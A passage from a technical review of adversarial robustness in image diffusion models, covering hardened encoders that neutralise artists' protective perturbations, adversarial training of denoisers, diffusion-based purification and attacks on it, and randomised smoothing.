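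They tested this with DreamBooth on five people from each of two face collections. The table shows their CelebA-HQ results, averaged over the nine protections. The identity score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the real person. The quality score is a face detection rate multiplied by a rating of image quality.

| Adapters in | Identity score | Quality score |
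|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Encoder and decoder | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Encoder only | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Decoder only | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The identity score rose most against Mist on the second collection, from 0.035 to 0.557 with adapters in both parts. Adapting the decoder alone barely affected identity, as one would expect if the damage happens in the encoder. But it raised the average quality score, so Peng and colleagues' description, "little to no effect", is slightly too strong.

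The results were less uniform when fine-tuning used low-rank adapters instead of DreamBooth. Identity improved for all nine protections on CelebA-HQ, but with adapters in both parts the quality score fell for two of them. Small differences probably mean little, because the paper gives the identity score for one unadapted protection on the second face collection as 0.390 in one table and 0.350 in another. It also has no scores for models fine-tuned on unprotected photographs, which would show how much of the damage CAT repaired. The evidence for artistic style is a set of example pictures in the manner of Monet.

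The two methods suit different users:

| | SRL-VAE | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | The encoder | Adapters in the encoder, or in both parts |
| Training pictures | 100,000 public pictures | The protected pictures themselves |
| Perturbations in training | New at each step, up to 8/255 | Fixed in advance, mostly up to 16/255 |
| Effect on clean codes | A loss term keeps them near the originals | No constraint |
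| Clean reconstruction | Slightly better PSNR and FID, slightly worse LPIPS | Not measured |
| Existing denoiser | Works without retraining | Fine-tuned on the corrected codes |

A company could replace its encoder with SRL-VAE without changing anything else. CAT is better suited to someone who wants to fine-tune on a set of protected pictures. That person may not care how CAT affects other pictures, and can switch the adapters off when encoding them.

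### Perturbations made for the old encoder

Neither SRL-VAE nor CAT reports results against perturbations computed on the hardened encoder. CAT trains its adapters on pictures that are already protected, so those perturbations were computed before the encoder was hardened. SRL-VAE doesn't state which encoder its test perturbations targeted. But it describes the test as measuring how far existing protections are neutralised, and it compares both encoders on the protected pictures, which suggests that the perturbations targeted the original encoder.

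This is the right test for an artist, because a painting published last year carries a perturbation made for last year's encoder, and the artist can't change the copies that others have saved. The test is too easy for a company whose attackers can obtain the new encoder. They would run PGD on SRL-VAE itself, and the drop in FID from 221.1 to 68.42 doesn't measure how well that would work. SRL-VAE would probably keep some of its advantage, because its training included attacks on its own current weights. But those attacks all tried to spoil the reconstruction, within 8/255 and in ten steps. A longer attack with a different aim might find weaknesses that training missed. The older VAE studies are stronger on this point, since they attacked each model after training it.

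### Who benefits from a hardened encoder

Lee and colleagues present SRL-VAE both as a defence against Nightshade, which they call malicious, and as a way to neutralise PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, which they describe as tools for protecting intellectual property. The encoder cannot distinguish the two uses, because both involve images whose pixels were changed slightly to shift their latent codes.

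One reason to harden the encoder is that a poisoned model gives its users wrong pictures, even if they had no part in collecting the training data. Developers could purify the training pictures instead, but Lee and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation for large collections, since nobody knows which pictures are poisoned and every one must be purified. A hardened encoder requires no extra computation per picture.

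Supporters can also argue that the protections were never reliable, as Hönig, Rando and colleagues did in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024). Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that Hönig's team could weaken Glaze and Mist with simple steps such as adding Gaussian noise or upscaling a picture. An artist who trusts a weak protection may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Peng and colleagues also say they broke the protections to encourage better ones.

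Zhao and colleagues add that a protection can fail without anyone trying to remove it, because owners compute perturbations against one model and users may prefer another. In a classifier, a perturbation that doesn't transfer only fails to cause an error, but an image editor rebuilds the picture, so a model that the perturbation doesn't affect may output a clean copy that anyone can then edit freely. One of their tools, VAE-Trans, fine-tunes an encoder on public pictures with the decoder fixed, much as SRL-VAE does, and needs no protected pictures for training.

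The case against hardening is that a protection can be useful without being unbreakable. PhotoGuard and Nightshade are meant only to make unwanted uses harder. Getting around them by upscaling a picture or training adapters takes some knowledge and a decision to defeat the artist's wishes. If a popular model came with a hardened encoder, everyone who used it would bypass the older protections automatically, including people who had never heard of them. Developers would benefit at the artists' expense and could make the change without asking them.

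Both sides have a point, one about publishing the methods and the other about making a hardened encoder the default. Keeping the methods secret would do little for artists, because a determined imitator could manage seven hours on four graphics cards. Making a hardened encoder the default would have a much larger effect, since it would remove the obstacle for casual users too. A developer worried mainly about poisoning could train its own model with the hardened encoder and still release an editor with the original one. This should be technically possible because the originality loss keeps the two encoders' codes for clean images similar, though nobody appears to have tested it.

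### How protection developers have responded

Among newer protections, Yang and colleagues designed theirs to withstand purification by a diffusion model. *VOID* (2026) builds on the finding that the part of the encoder that produces the mean damps protective perturbations. Its perturbations are designed to increase the uncertainty of the latent code instead, and also to counteract the prompt's guidance during denoising.

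Different measures may explain why this appears to contradict Xue and colleagues, who found that the largest change in the code was up to ten times the largest change in the pixels. Stable Diffusion's code has 48 times fewer entries than the picture, so if each entry changed five times as much as each pixel value, the overall length of the change would still be more than a quarter smaller in the code than in the picture.

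An attack that enlarges $\sigma$ would not affect an editor that uses the mean code and skips the random draw. In the small VAEs that Camuto and colleagues attacked, most of the damage came through the mean. The originality loss in SRL-VAE covers $\sigma$ only on clean images, so SRL-VAE's resistance to attacks on $\sigma$ is unknown.

Other developers still design for the original encoder. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) protects a model's output from people who want to train a rival model on it. It trains a network to add perturbations that move each picture's code towards that of a fixed black-and-white image, and applies random transformations during training so that the effect survives processing. The codes come from a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion's encoder, so the network isn't trained against rival models that use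 a hardened encoder.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes that the model's provider train the autoencoder to decode each protected picture to a high-contrast pattern assigned to it, while keeping the original code and reconstruction of unprotected pictures. This is nearly the reverse of SRL-VAE, since it makes the encoder more sensitive to one kind of perturbation. The training also aims to preserve this behaviour when someone later modifies the model.

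The proposal would protect artists only if the provider cooperates. It may also be easy to avoid in models whose weights are public. The denoiser should still work with the old autoencoder because clean pictures keep their original codes, so anyone who saved that autoencoder could swap it back in.

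## Adversarial training of the denoiser

SRL-VAE's encoder learned to give a perturbed picture nearly the same code as the clean one, much as a robust classifier gives both the same label. Directly training a denoiser to give both the same output fails, because its noise estimate usually has to change when its input does.

### The right response to a shifted input

Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise level is $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$. The noisy input is then $x_t=0.6\,x_0+0.8\,\epsilon$, which also has variance 1. The best estimate of the noise is $0.8\,x_t$, and that of the clean value is $0.6\,x_t$. If the input shifts by 0.1, the noise estimate should therefore shift by 0.08, whereas under invariance, the rule used for classifiers, it would not change.

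The noising formula links the two estimates. A shift $v$ in the input has to show up somewhere:

$$v=0.6\,\Delta\hat x_0+0.8\,\Delta\hat\epsilon .$$

Any part of the shift that the noise estimate doesn't account for changes the clean estimate instead. A rule that makes the noise estimate ignore the shift is meant to make the model steadier, but it makes the clean estimate much less steady. Here the clean estimate moves by $v/0.6\approx1.67v$, almost three times as far as it should. Near pure noise, where the factor in front of $\Delta\hat x_0$ is about 0.006, it would move more than 150 times as far as the input did.

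Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, tried the invariant version and found that it fails in practice. On CIFAR-10 it gave an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training. They replaced it with *equivariance*, which means that the output should move with the input in a prescribed way. Their loss is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\mathrm{adv}},t)-[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\big\|^2,$$

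$$x_t^{\mathrm{adv}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\delta).$$

The first term is the usual denoising loss. The second compares the network's noise estimates at two nearby inputs and asks them to differ by $\delta$. But the inputs themselves differ by only $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$, which is $0.8\,\delta$ in the Gaussian example. The target therefore moves 1.25 times as far as the input, where the exact answer is 0.8. (An earlier formula in the paper moves both by $\delta$, a ratio of 1, but the training algorithm uses the scaling above.)

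| Rule, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$ | Noise estimate moves by | Clean estimate moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer for Gaussian data | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Invariant noise estimate | 0 | 1.67 |
| Briglia and colleagues' target | 1.25 | 0 |

The last row holds at every noise level. With this scaling, the noise estimate is equivariant exactly when the clean-image estimate is invariant. This is the same invariance rule used for classifiers, applied to the clean-image estimate, where it makes more sense than it does for the noise estimate.

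This target is still not quite right. If the data have variance $s^2$ instead of 1, the exact noise estimate moves by $0.8/(0.36s^2+0.64)$ times the shift, and this factor equals 1.25 only when $s^2=0$. The target is therefore correct for a shift that points away from all realistic images. When the shift is along a direction in which real images differ, the estimate of the clean image should move, as the covariance formula for the ideal denoiser requires. The second term therefore tends to remove both noise in the training pictures and real differences between them.

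The ordinary denoising loss counteracts this effect. In the Gaussian example, consider the linear denoiser that minimises the whole loss at the paper's default settings. Its clean estimate moves by about 0.55 times the shift with random perturbations and 0.49 times with adversarial ones, whereas the exact factor is 0.6. This distortion is moderate at one noise level, but the sampler applies the denoiser hundreds of times.

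### Random and adversarial perturbations

Briglia and colleagues set the size of the perturbation separately at each time step. Every entry of $\delta$ lies between $-r(t)$ and $r(t)$, with

$$r(t)=\frac{\big(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)^{\omega}+\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad \omega=2,\quad\gamma=\frac{8}{255}.$$

When $\delta$ enters the noising formula, the denominator cancels, so the noisy image changes by at most $(1-\bar\alpha_t)+8/255$ per entry. This bound is large near pure noise, where little of the picture remains to damage, and shrinks while the picture's content forms, because a large perturbation then could merge two different modes of the data. The bound never falls below $8/255$, because Briglia and colleagues found that the model otherwise keeps the noise in its training data. During training, they also vary $\gamma$ at random between half and twice its usual value.

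The random version draws $\delta$ uniformly within these limits. The adversarial version starts from the same draw, takes one gradient step to change the noise estimate as much as possible, and clips the result to these limits. It makes training about 2.5 times slower.

This search maximises the change in the noise estimate, whereas the loss penalises the gap between that change and $\delta$. An ideal denoiser's noise estimate usually changes most in the directions where its clean estimate changes least, except where the picture is highly ambiguous. The search may therefore favour directions in which the loss is already small.

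The adversarial version nonetheless did much better than the random one. When the CIFAR-10 training images contained Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the FID was 24.7 with adversarial perturbations and 79.2 with random ones. At 0.2, the FIDs were 24.8 and 68.0. Ordinary training scored 58.1 at the lower noise level, better than the random version, although the paper describes even the random version as far ahead of ordinary training. Some of the adversarial version's advantage may come only from its larger perturbations. The gradient step adds to the random start, and in the one-dimensional example it makes the mean squared perturbation about 2.5 times as large. Random perturbations of equal average size would have made a fairer comparison.

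### Bad training data

Briglia and colleagues mainly tested whether a model can learn the right distribution from corrupted examples. They began with points in three dimensions, where the result can be seen in a plot. One data set lay near the plane $x+y+z=30$, and another consisted of three tight clusters. They added either stronger noise of the same kind or outliers spread evenly through the surrounding space. In the plots, the ordinarily trained model fits the corruption and adds a faint extra mode to the plane data, while the equivariant model stays close to the true shape. The equivariant model's samples also vary less than the data do, which Briglia and colleagues describe as trading variability for resilience.

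Next they built a set of butterfly pictures with a known distribution by reducing 32-by-32 colour photographs to 25 principal components, which kept 70% of the variance, and generating every picture from those components. A good sample should lie on this 25-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, so its distance from the subspace measures the error exactly. On clean data the ordinary and equivariant models did about equally well. When 90% of the training pictures carried Gaussian noise, both equivariant versions were clearly better, and the adversarial one removed the noise best. Invariance did badly at a weight of 0.3 and was still well behind at 0.03.

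However, the distance can't detect a lack of variety, which is the failure one would expect from this training loss. A model that always generated the same butterfly would score perfectly as long as that butterfly lay on the subspace.

FID is sensitive to lost variety. The table gives results for three datasets of real photographs, with ordinary training before the arrow and adversarial training after it. Briglia and colleagues always computed FID against the clean images.

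| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | LSUN bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 7.2 → 28.7 | 3.5 → 19.8 | 9.9 → 57.1 |
| 90% noisy, standard deviation 0.1 | 58.1 → 24.7 | 54.9 → 14.5 | 53.8 → 44.1 |
| 90% noisy, standard deviation 0.2 | 102.7 → 24.8 | 96.0 → 16.5 | 95.9 → 44.3 |

The gains on noisy data are large, particularly for CIFAR-10 and faces. Doubling the noise, to 40% of the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values, hardly affects the adversarially trained model. The method can also be used without knowing how strong the noise is or which images are noisy, which earlier methods for training on corrupted data often require. The benefit is smaller on bedrooms, and with the DDIM sampler it almost disappears at the lower noise level, where the FID falls only from 50.5 to 48.9.

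Adversarial training also raises FID sharply when the training data is clean, fourfold on CIFAR-10 and almost sixfold on the other two datasets. Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight and point out that the images look smoother, with less background clutter. But anyone with a reasonably clean dataset would give up a lot of image quality for robustness they don't need.

More surprisingly, the adversarially trained models did better after training on noisy images than on clean ones in all three datasets. The Gaussian example suggests that if the loss always removes some variation, training on noisy images lets it remove noise, which is harmless, whereas training on clean images leaves only real detail to remove.

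The same smoothing makes it harder to assess the claim about *memorisation*, the tendency of a model to reproduce its training pictures. Briglia and colleagues trained both models on clean CIFAR-10, generated 50,000 pictures from each, and compared them with the training set using the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. They treat a similarity above 0.9 as a near-duplicate. The adversarially trained model produced visibly fewer near-duplicates, although the paper shows only a histogram and gives no count. Pictures that have lost detail will resemble all real photographs less closely, including ones the model never saw. Comparing the generated pictures with held-out photographs too would show whether the model had memorised less or its pictures had only become blurrier.

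Gaussian noise is also a mild kind of bad data, since it has no preferred direction and averages out over many pictures. The paper mentions poisoning as one reason to want robust training, but the corruption in its photographs is random. Nightshade's perturbations have a preferred direction and don't average out, so a model's tolerance of random noise is little evidence that it would tolerate poisoned data.

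### The sampler's own errors

A diffusion model also perturbs its own inputs. The denoiser is trained on real images with the correct amount of noise added, but during sampling its input is the output of the previous step, which contains errors from the network and from the finite step size. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi et al., 2025) uses adversarial training to make the denoiser more robust to these errors. Language models have a similar problem, known as *exposure bias*, because they are trained on human text but generate each new word from text that includes their own output.

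Under ordinary training, the paper's bound on the total error grows with every sampling step. Wang and colleagues therefore train for the worst distribution of inputs near the correct one, an approach called *distributionally robust optimisation*:

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\ \sup_{\tilde q_t}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q_t(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $q$ is the correct distribution of noisy images, and $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1})$ is the model's sampling step. The supremum runs over alternative distributions $\tilde q_t$ whose inputs $x_{t+1}$ stay within a KL divergence $\eta_0$ of the correct ones but whose outputs $x_t$ are exactly right, so the model has to learn a step that leads back to the correct distribution even when it starts slightly off. Wang and colleagues prove that if every term is at most $\eta_0$, and the starting noise is also within $\eta_0$,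 then the finished images are within $\eta_0$ too, so the errors no longer build up. The guarantee depends on training making the worst case that small, which nobody can check directly.

Nor can anyone search over all nearby distributions. Wang and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with a certain unknown shift $\delta_t$ added to each input, and that this shift is probably small. They then replace the unknown shift with the worst one of limited length:

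$$\min_\theta\sum_t\mathbb E\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right\|^2\right].$$

The training target is the noise that would produce the shifted input from the clean image $x_0$. The clean image takes the place of a classifier's label, so this is standard adversarial training adapted to a network that outputs noise.

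At $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$ the target again moves 1.25 times as far as the input, but it starts from the actual noise $\epsilon$ in a training example, whereas Briglia and colleagues' second term starts from the network's own estimate. The network therefore still has to average over the possible clean images, which preserves most of its proper response. If $\delta$ were random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best noise estimate in the Gaussian example would move by 0.804 times the shift, very close to the exact value of 0.8. Choosing the worst $\delta$ pulls the response further towards 1.25, and the size of this effect depends on the limit on $\delta$.

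Ordinary adversarial training is slow because it needs several gradient computations to find each perturbation. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper variant. For each batch of images, time steps and noise draws, they begin with $\delta=0$ and repeat the following three or five times:

1. Compute the loss with the current $\delta$.
2. From a single backward pass, obtain its gradients with respect to both the input and the weights.
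3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and update the weights to lower it.

For the same number of weight updates, this takes about as much compute as normal training. It was 2.6 times faster than training with PGD and gave similar or better images.

They fine-tuned ADM, an existing pixel-space U-Net, on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64 ImageNet. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it for just as long with the ordinary loss, and with a method that adds random Gaussian perturbations but leaves the target unchanged. The table shows FID with the DDIM sampler.

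| Data and number of steps | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 steps | 29.3 | 43.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 12.1 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 steps | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, 5 steps | 60.3 | 76.5 | 43.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 steps | 15.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 50 steps | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Adversarial training performed better in nearly all comparisons across four samplers, and most of the exceptions occurred with many steps. On ImageNet with DPM-Solver, a fast deterministic sampler, it achieved an FID of 17.4 at 5 steps, compared with 27.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, but it was slightly worse at 50 steps (4.3 against 4.2). This fits the theory, because using fewer steps makes each step longer, which causes larger errors for the denoiser to correct.

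Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to a *consistency model*, which learns to map any noisy image directly to the clean one and so needs only a few steps. The model learns from approximate sampling paths, and the adversarial perturbation simulates the error in those paths. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, FID fell from 25.4 to 23.3 for one-step generation and from 11.6 to 10.3 for four-step generation. CLIP scores, which measure how well images match their prompts, rose slightly.

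Briglia and colleagues also report better results with fewer steps, but their evidence is weaker. On CIFAR-10 with 300 steps, their model had an FID of 37.9 and the ordinary model 224.4. With 500 steps the scores were 24.3 and 28.1, and with the full 1000 the ordinary model was far ahead, at 7.2 against 28.7. The ordinary model's poor score at 300 steps reflects the sampler more than the denoiser. Wang and colleagues' unmodified ADM had already reached 22.6 in 10 steps with a sampler designed for skipping steps.

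Perturbation size may be the main reason one method improves clean-data quality and the other damages it. In the settings Wang and colleagues searched, the perturbation of a whole picture has length at most 2 when the network trains on it. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, Briglia and colleagues' random perturbations typically move a CIFAR-10 picture by a length of about 21, and their adversarial ones move it further. The small perturbations resemble a sampler's mistakes, while the large ones can hide real differences between pictures.

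"Adversarial" sometimes refers to GAN-style training in this literature. *ADT* (2025) also reduces the gap between training and sampling, but by running the sampler during training and using a second network to distinguish the results from real images.

### Resistance to an attacker

Only Briglia and colleagues deliberately attack the finished model in their experiments. Their attacker has full access to the model and can alter the noisy image between sampling steps. At each attacked step, the attacker shifts the image along the gradient that most changes the average of the next noisy image. The table gives the FID when the attacker intervenes in some or all of the 1000 steps.

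| Share of steps attacked | Ordinary model, single gradient step | Adversarially trained, single gradient step | Ordinary model, PGD | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 131.7 | 52.0 | 134.5 | 55.8 |
| 75% | 190.4 | 90.7 | 200.3 | 98.1 |
| 100% | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.1 | 128.6 |

The adversarially trained model's FID is about half the ordinary model's or less in almost every row. The attack computes its gradients on the model it is attacking, and PGD did little more damage than a single gradient step, which gives some confidence in the result. However, both versions of the attack account for only one sampling step. A perturbation optimized for its effect on the final image could exploit how small errors compound across steps.

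In the table, the adversarially trained model scored 19.3 with a quarter of its steps under attack, which is oddly better than the 28.7 that the clean-trained CIFAR-10 model scored without any attack. If both scores come from the same model under the same test conditions, the attack improved its images, perhaps by restoring some of the variation that training had removed. A row for random perturbations of the same size would help show how much of the effect depends on the attacker's choices.

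Few real attackers are in this position, and those who are could replace the picture instead. Briglia and colleagues present the attack mainly as a tool for studying sensitivity, and it is useful for that. The more common attack, on a photograph that someone else will edit, already mostly fails against pixel-space models. Against latent diffusion models, it works through the encoder, which adversarial training of the denoiser does not make any less fragile.

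A hardened denoiser might still help against encoder attacks by treating the wrong code as a noisy version of the right one. This is conceivable because the perturbations in Briglia and colleagues' training are large enough to cover sizeable changes in a latent code. But an encoder attack can produce the code of a different, plausible picture. A denoiser that ignored such a change would also ignore much of what distinguishes one photograph from another, so it would work poorly for image editing.

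Wang and colleagues promise "better adversarial robustness" in their title, but their main experiments measure only the quality of images generated without an attacker. Their training gives little reason to expect strong resistance to an attack, because changing every pixel value by 16/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 7 on the scale these models use, more than three times the length of the longest perturbation in their training. The method makes a good sampler more accurate, especially when it takes few steps, but its effect against a deliberate attack has not yet been measured.

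## Diffusion models used to remove or to construct adversarial images

A denoiser can also protect other networks. *Purification* passes an image through a diffusion model before classification to try to remove any adversarial perturbation. The classifier needs no retraining, and its owner doesn't need to know which attack to expect. With fixed noise draws, a purifier is a deterministic function from image to image, so researchers can measure both its gain and how well it stops attacks. Experiments on purifiers are therefore among the most direct tests of whether a smooth diffusion map resists attack.

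### How purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022):

1. Add noise to the suspect image with the usual noising formula, up to a chosen step $t^*$ well short of pure noise.
2. Run the random sampler from $t^*$ back to a clean image.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The usual explanation is that the noise overwhelms the perturbation, and the denoiser then restores a clean image because it was trained on clean images. The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) notes that too little noise leaves some of the perturbation behind, while too much destroys the image's content. According to *LightPure* (2024), a $t^*$ of 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule is enough, depending on the data set.

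At step 100 of the 1000-step schedule used by Ho and colleagues, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.90, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and each pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Like the noise that an image editor adds, this noise doesn't hide a perturbation whose pattern is known. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with PGD at a limit of 8/255, and at step 100 their perturbations are still about 6.4 times as long as the noise's typical component in the same direction. If purification removes the perturbation, it must do so mostly during denoising.

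Purification also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that purifying from step 100 cut a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.1% to 85.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 57.5%.

Purification is also slow. Mei, Dong and Xu (2025) report in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* that DiffPure uses 14.26 trillion arithmetic operations per picture, compared with 1.12 billion for ResNet-18, a common small classifier. Nie and colleagues list the running time as a limitation, along with DiffPure's inability to defend against colour changes.

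### When the attacker knows the random draws

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure outperformed adversarial training, often by a large margin. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 70.64% accuracy under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Liu and Wei recount that two later evaluations with stronger attacks put the figure at about 46%. Diffusion models have done more for robustness at this limit by supplying training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier adversarially on generated images and reached 70.69%.

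Much of the difficulty in evaluating DiffPure comes from its randomness. The attacker has to choose a perturbation before the purifier draws its noise, so the usual attack averages gradients over several draws. Liu and colleagues compared this attacker with one who also knew some or all of the draws in advance. They used a pixel-space model on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8/255:

| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Accuracy under attack |
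|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% |
| The noise added to the picture | 45.4% |
| The noise drawn during sampling | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

With the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise during the reverse process, an attacker who knew the noise added at the start could remove almost all the protection. Liu and colleagues also plotted how the classifier's loss changes around a picture. The loss rises steeply in the direction that an attacker with full knowledge finds, and much more gently in the direction found by averaging. An adversarially trained classifier has a fairly flat loss in all directions, whereas purification mostly makes the steep direction hard to find.

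Liu and Wei independently found the same collapse:

| Data set | New draws, ordinary attack | New draws, averaged gradients | Attacker knows the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The ImageNet figures may still be too high because Liu and Wei computed them with an attack that calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this approximation works for simple filters and JPEG compression but works poorly for diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even clean images.

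Random draws affect the purified output far more than the adversarial perturbation does. When Liu and Wei purified one clean picture many times, the results lay an average distance of 3.28 from their centre (for pixel values between 0 and 1). When they fixed the draws and varied the picture within a radius of about 1, the average distance was only 0.24. Attacked pictures were also further from the clean original after purification (3.64) than before it (1.08), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that purification restores the original picture.

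An attack computed for one set of draws therefore transfers badly to another. Its direction has a correlation of 0.08 with the best direction for the new draws, and averaging gradients raises this to 0.17. Liu and Wei model the harmful directions around a picture as a cap on a sphere, centred on the best attack. A perturbation succeeds if its component along that central direction exceeds a threshold. In this model, an attack with a correlation of 0.17 is about as effective as the best attack scaled down to a sixth of the size. They tested the model on a classifier without a purifier, gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial direction for 1,000 pictures. For most pictures, accuracy dropped abruptly at some point, as the model predicts.

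Liu and Wei call the effect of randomness *gradient masking*, meaning that it hides good attacks without removing them, while Liu and colleagues regard it as real protection. In a further test, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 possible sets of random draws. The perturbation that averaged over all of them raised the loss only moderately, so there may be no perturbation that works well for every draw.

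Which view is right depends on how someone uses the purifier. A service that secretly draws new noise for each picture keeps the attacker from finding the best direction. But an attacker who can submit the same picture many times needs only one favourable draw, and a predictable random seed would let the attacker work out the draws. The 23.7% figure is for the purifier with its randomness removed, so it is a pessimistic estimate for a single attempt against secret draws.

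Robustness estimates tend to be too high when the purifier's random draws are kept secret from the attacker, because attacking a purifier takes so much computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet-sized pictures thoroughly. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the attack from 20 PGD steps with 10 draws each to 200 steps with 20 draws each lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 56.0% to 48.9%. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier for 100 steps with gradients through the entire defence and estimated its worst-case robustness at 14.1% (nine of 64 pictures).

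### Whether the remaining protection comes from smoothness

Even when the attacker knows every draw, purification still protects some pictures that the bare classifier would get wrong. Liu and Wei trace this to *compression*, which is low average gain. They fix the draws, add random perturbations of about the attack's size, and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. They then predict the accuracy under attack in two steps. First they measure how large a perturbation the bare classifier can withstand at each purified picture. Then they count how many pictures would survive an attack shrunk by the average gain. On CIFAR-10, with purification from step 100, the results were:

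| Purifier | Average gain | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM sampler | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Random sampler | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random sampler, no noise added first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions are good for such a simple measure. The last row is evidence against the usual explanation of DiffPure, that noise masks the perturbation, because leaving out the noise improved accuracy under attack. Adding more noise and denoising for longer also improved accuracy, which rose with the random sampler from 0.1% at step 10 to 35.3% at step 150. The last two predictions are too high, as expected if the attacker picks directions that the purifier compresses less than average.

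Gaussian data show which directions those are. Suppose pictures have standard deviation $s$ along some direction, and the sampler takes very short steps. With fixed draws, the complete purifier's gain in that direction is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,s}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

for the DDIM sampler and $g^2$ for the random sampler. At step 100, a direction with $s=1$ has a gain of 0.95 with DDIM and 0.90 with the random sampler. In a direction with $s=0.05$, where pictures hardly vary, the gains are 0.15 and 0.02. The purifier keeps changes that could turn one realistic picture into another and removes most of the rest. The formula also explains why the random sampler compresses more than DDIM in Liu and Wei's measurements, although real pictures are not Gaussian.

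So purification works partly because the map has low gain in most directions, but its gain must also be very uneven. A scaled isometry would be a bad purifier because it would shrink the perturbation and the picture's content by the same factor. The isometry losses described earlier favor even gain, so they work against purification. The steep loss in Liu and colleagues' plots also shows that low average gain doesn't guarantee low worst-case gain.

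Liu and colleagues tried to flatten that loss by fine-tuning the denoiser on adversarial perturbations. They chose perturbations that would mislead a classifier after denoising, then replaced their values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order to resemble the noise the denoiser expects. Against attacks using averaged gradients, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 51.5% for their own purifier and from 56.0% to 62.1% for DiffPure. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the draws, and the loss became flatter. Perturbations chosen only to increase the squared denoising error did not improve accuracy (47.0%). The purifier evidently benefits from lower gain in the directions to which classifiers are sensitive, which smoothing aimed at the denoiser's own error doesn't provide. The fine-tuning worsened the model's FID from 3.2 to 5.2.

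### Randomised smoothing

Adding noise can also give a proved guarantee, provided that the classifier averages over many draws instead of using one. In *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Changing the picture by $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations. The classifier most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so for any classifier at all, the winner's probability stays at or above

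$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

and by the same argument the runner-up's rises to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$. The label cannot change while the first number is larger than the second, which holds for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

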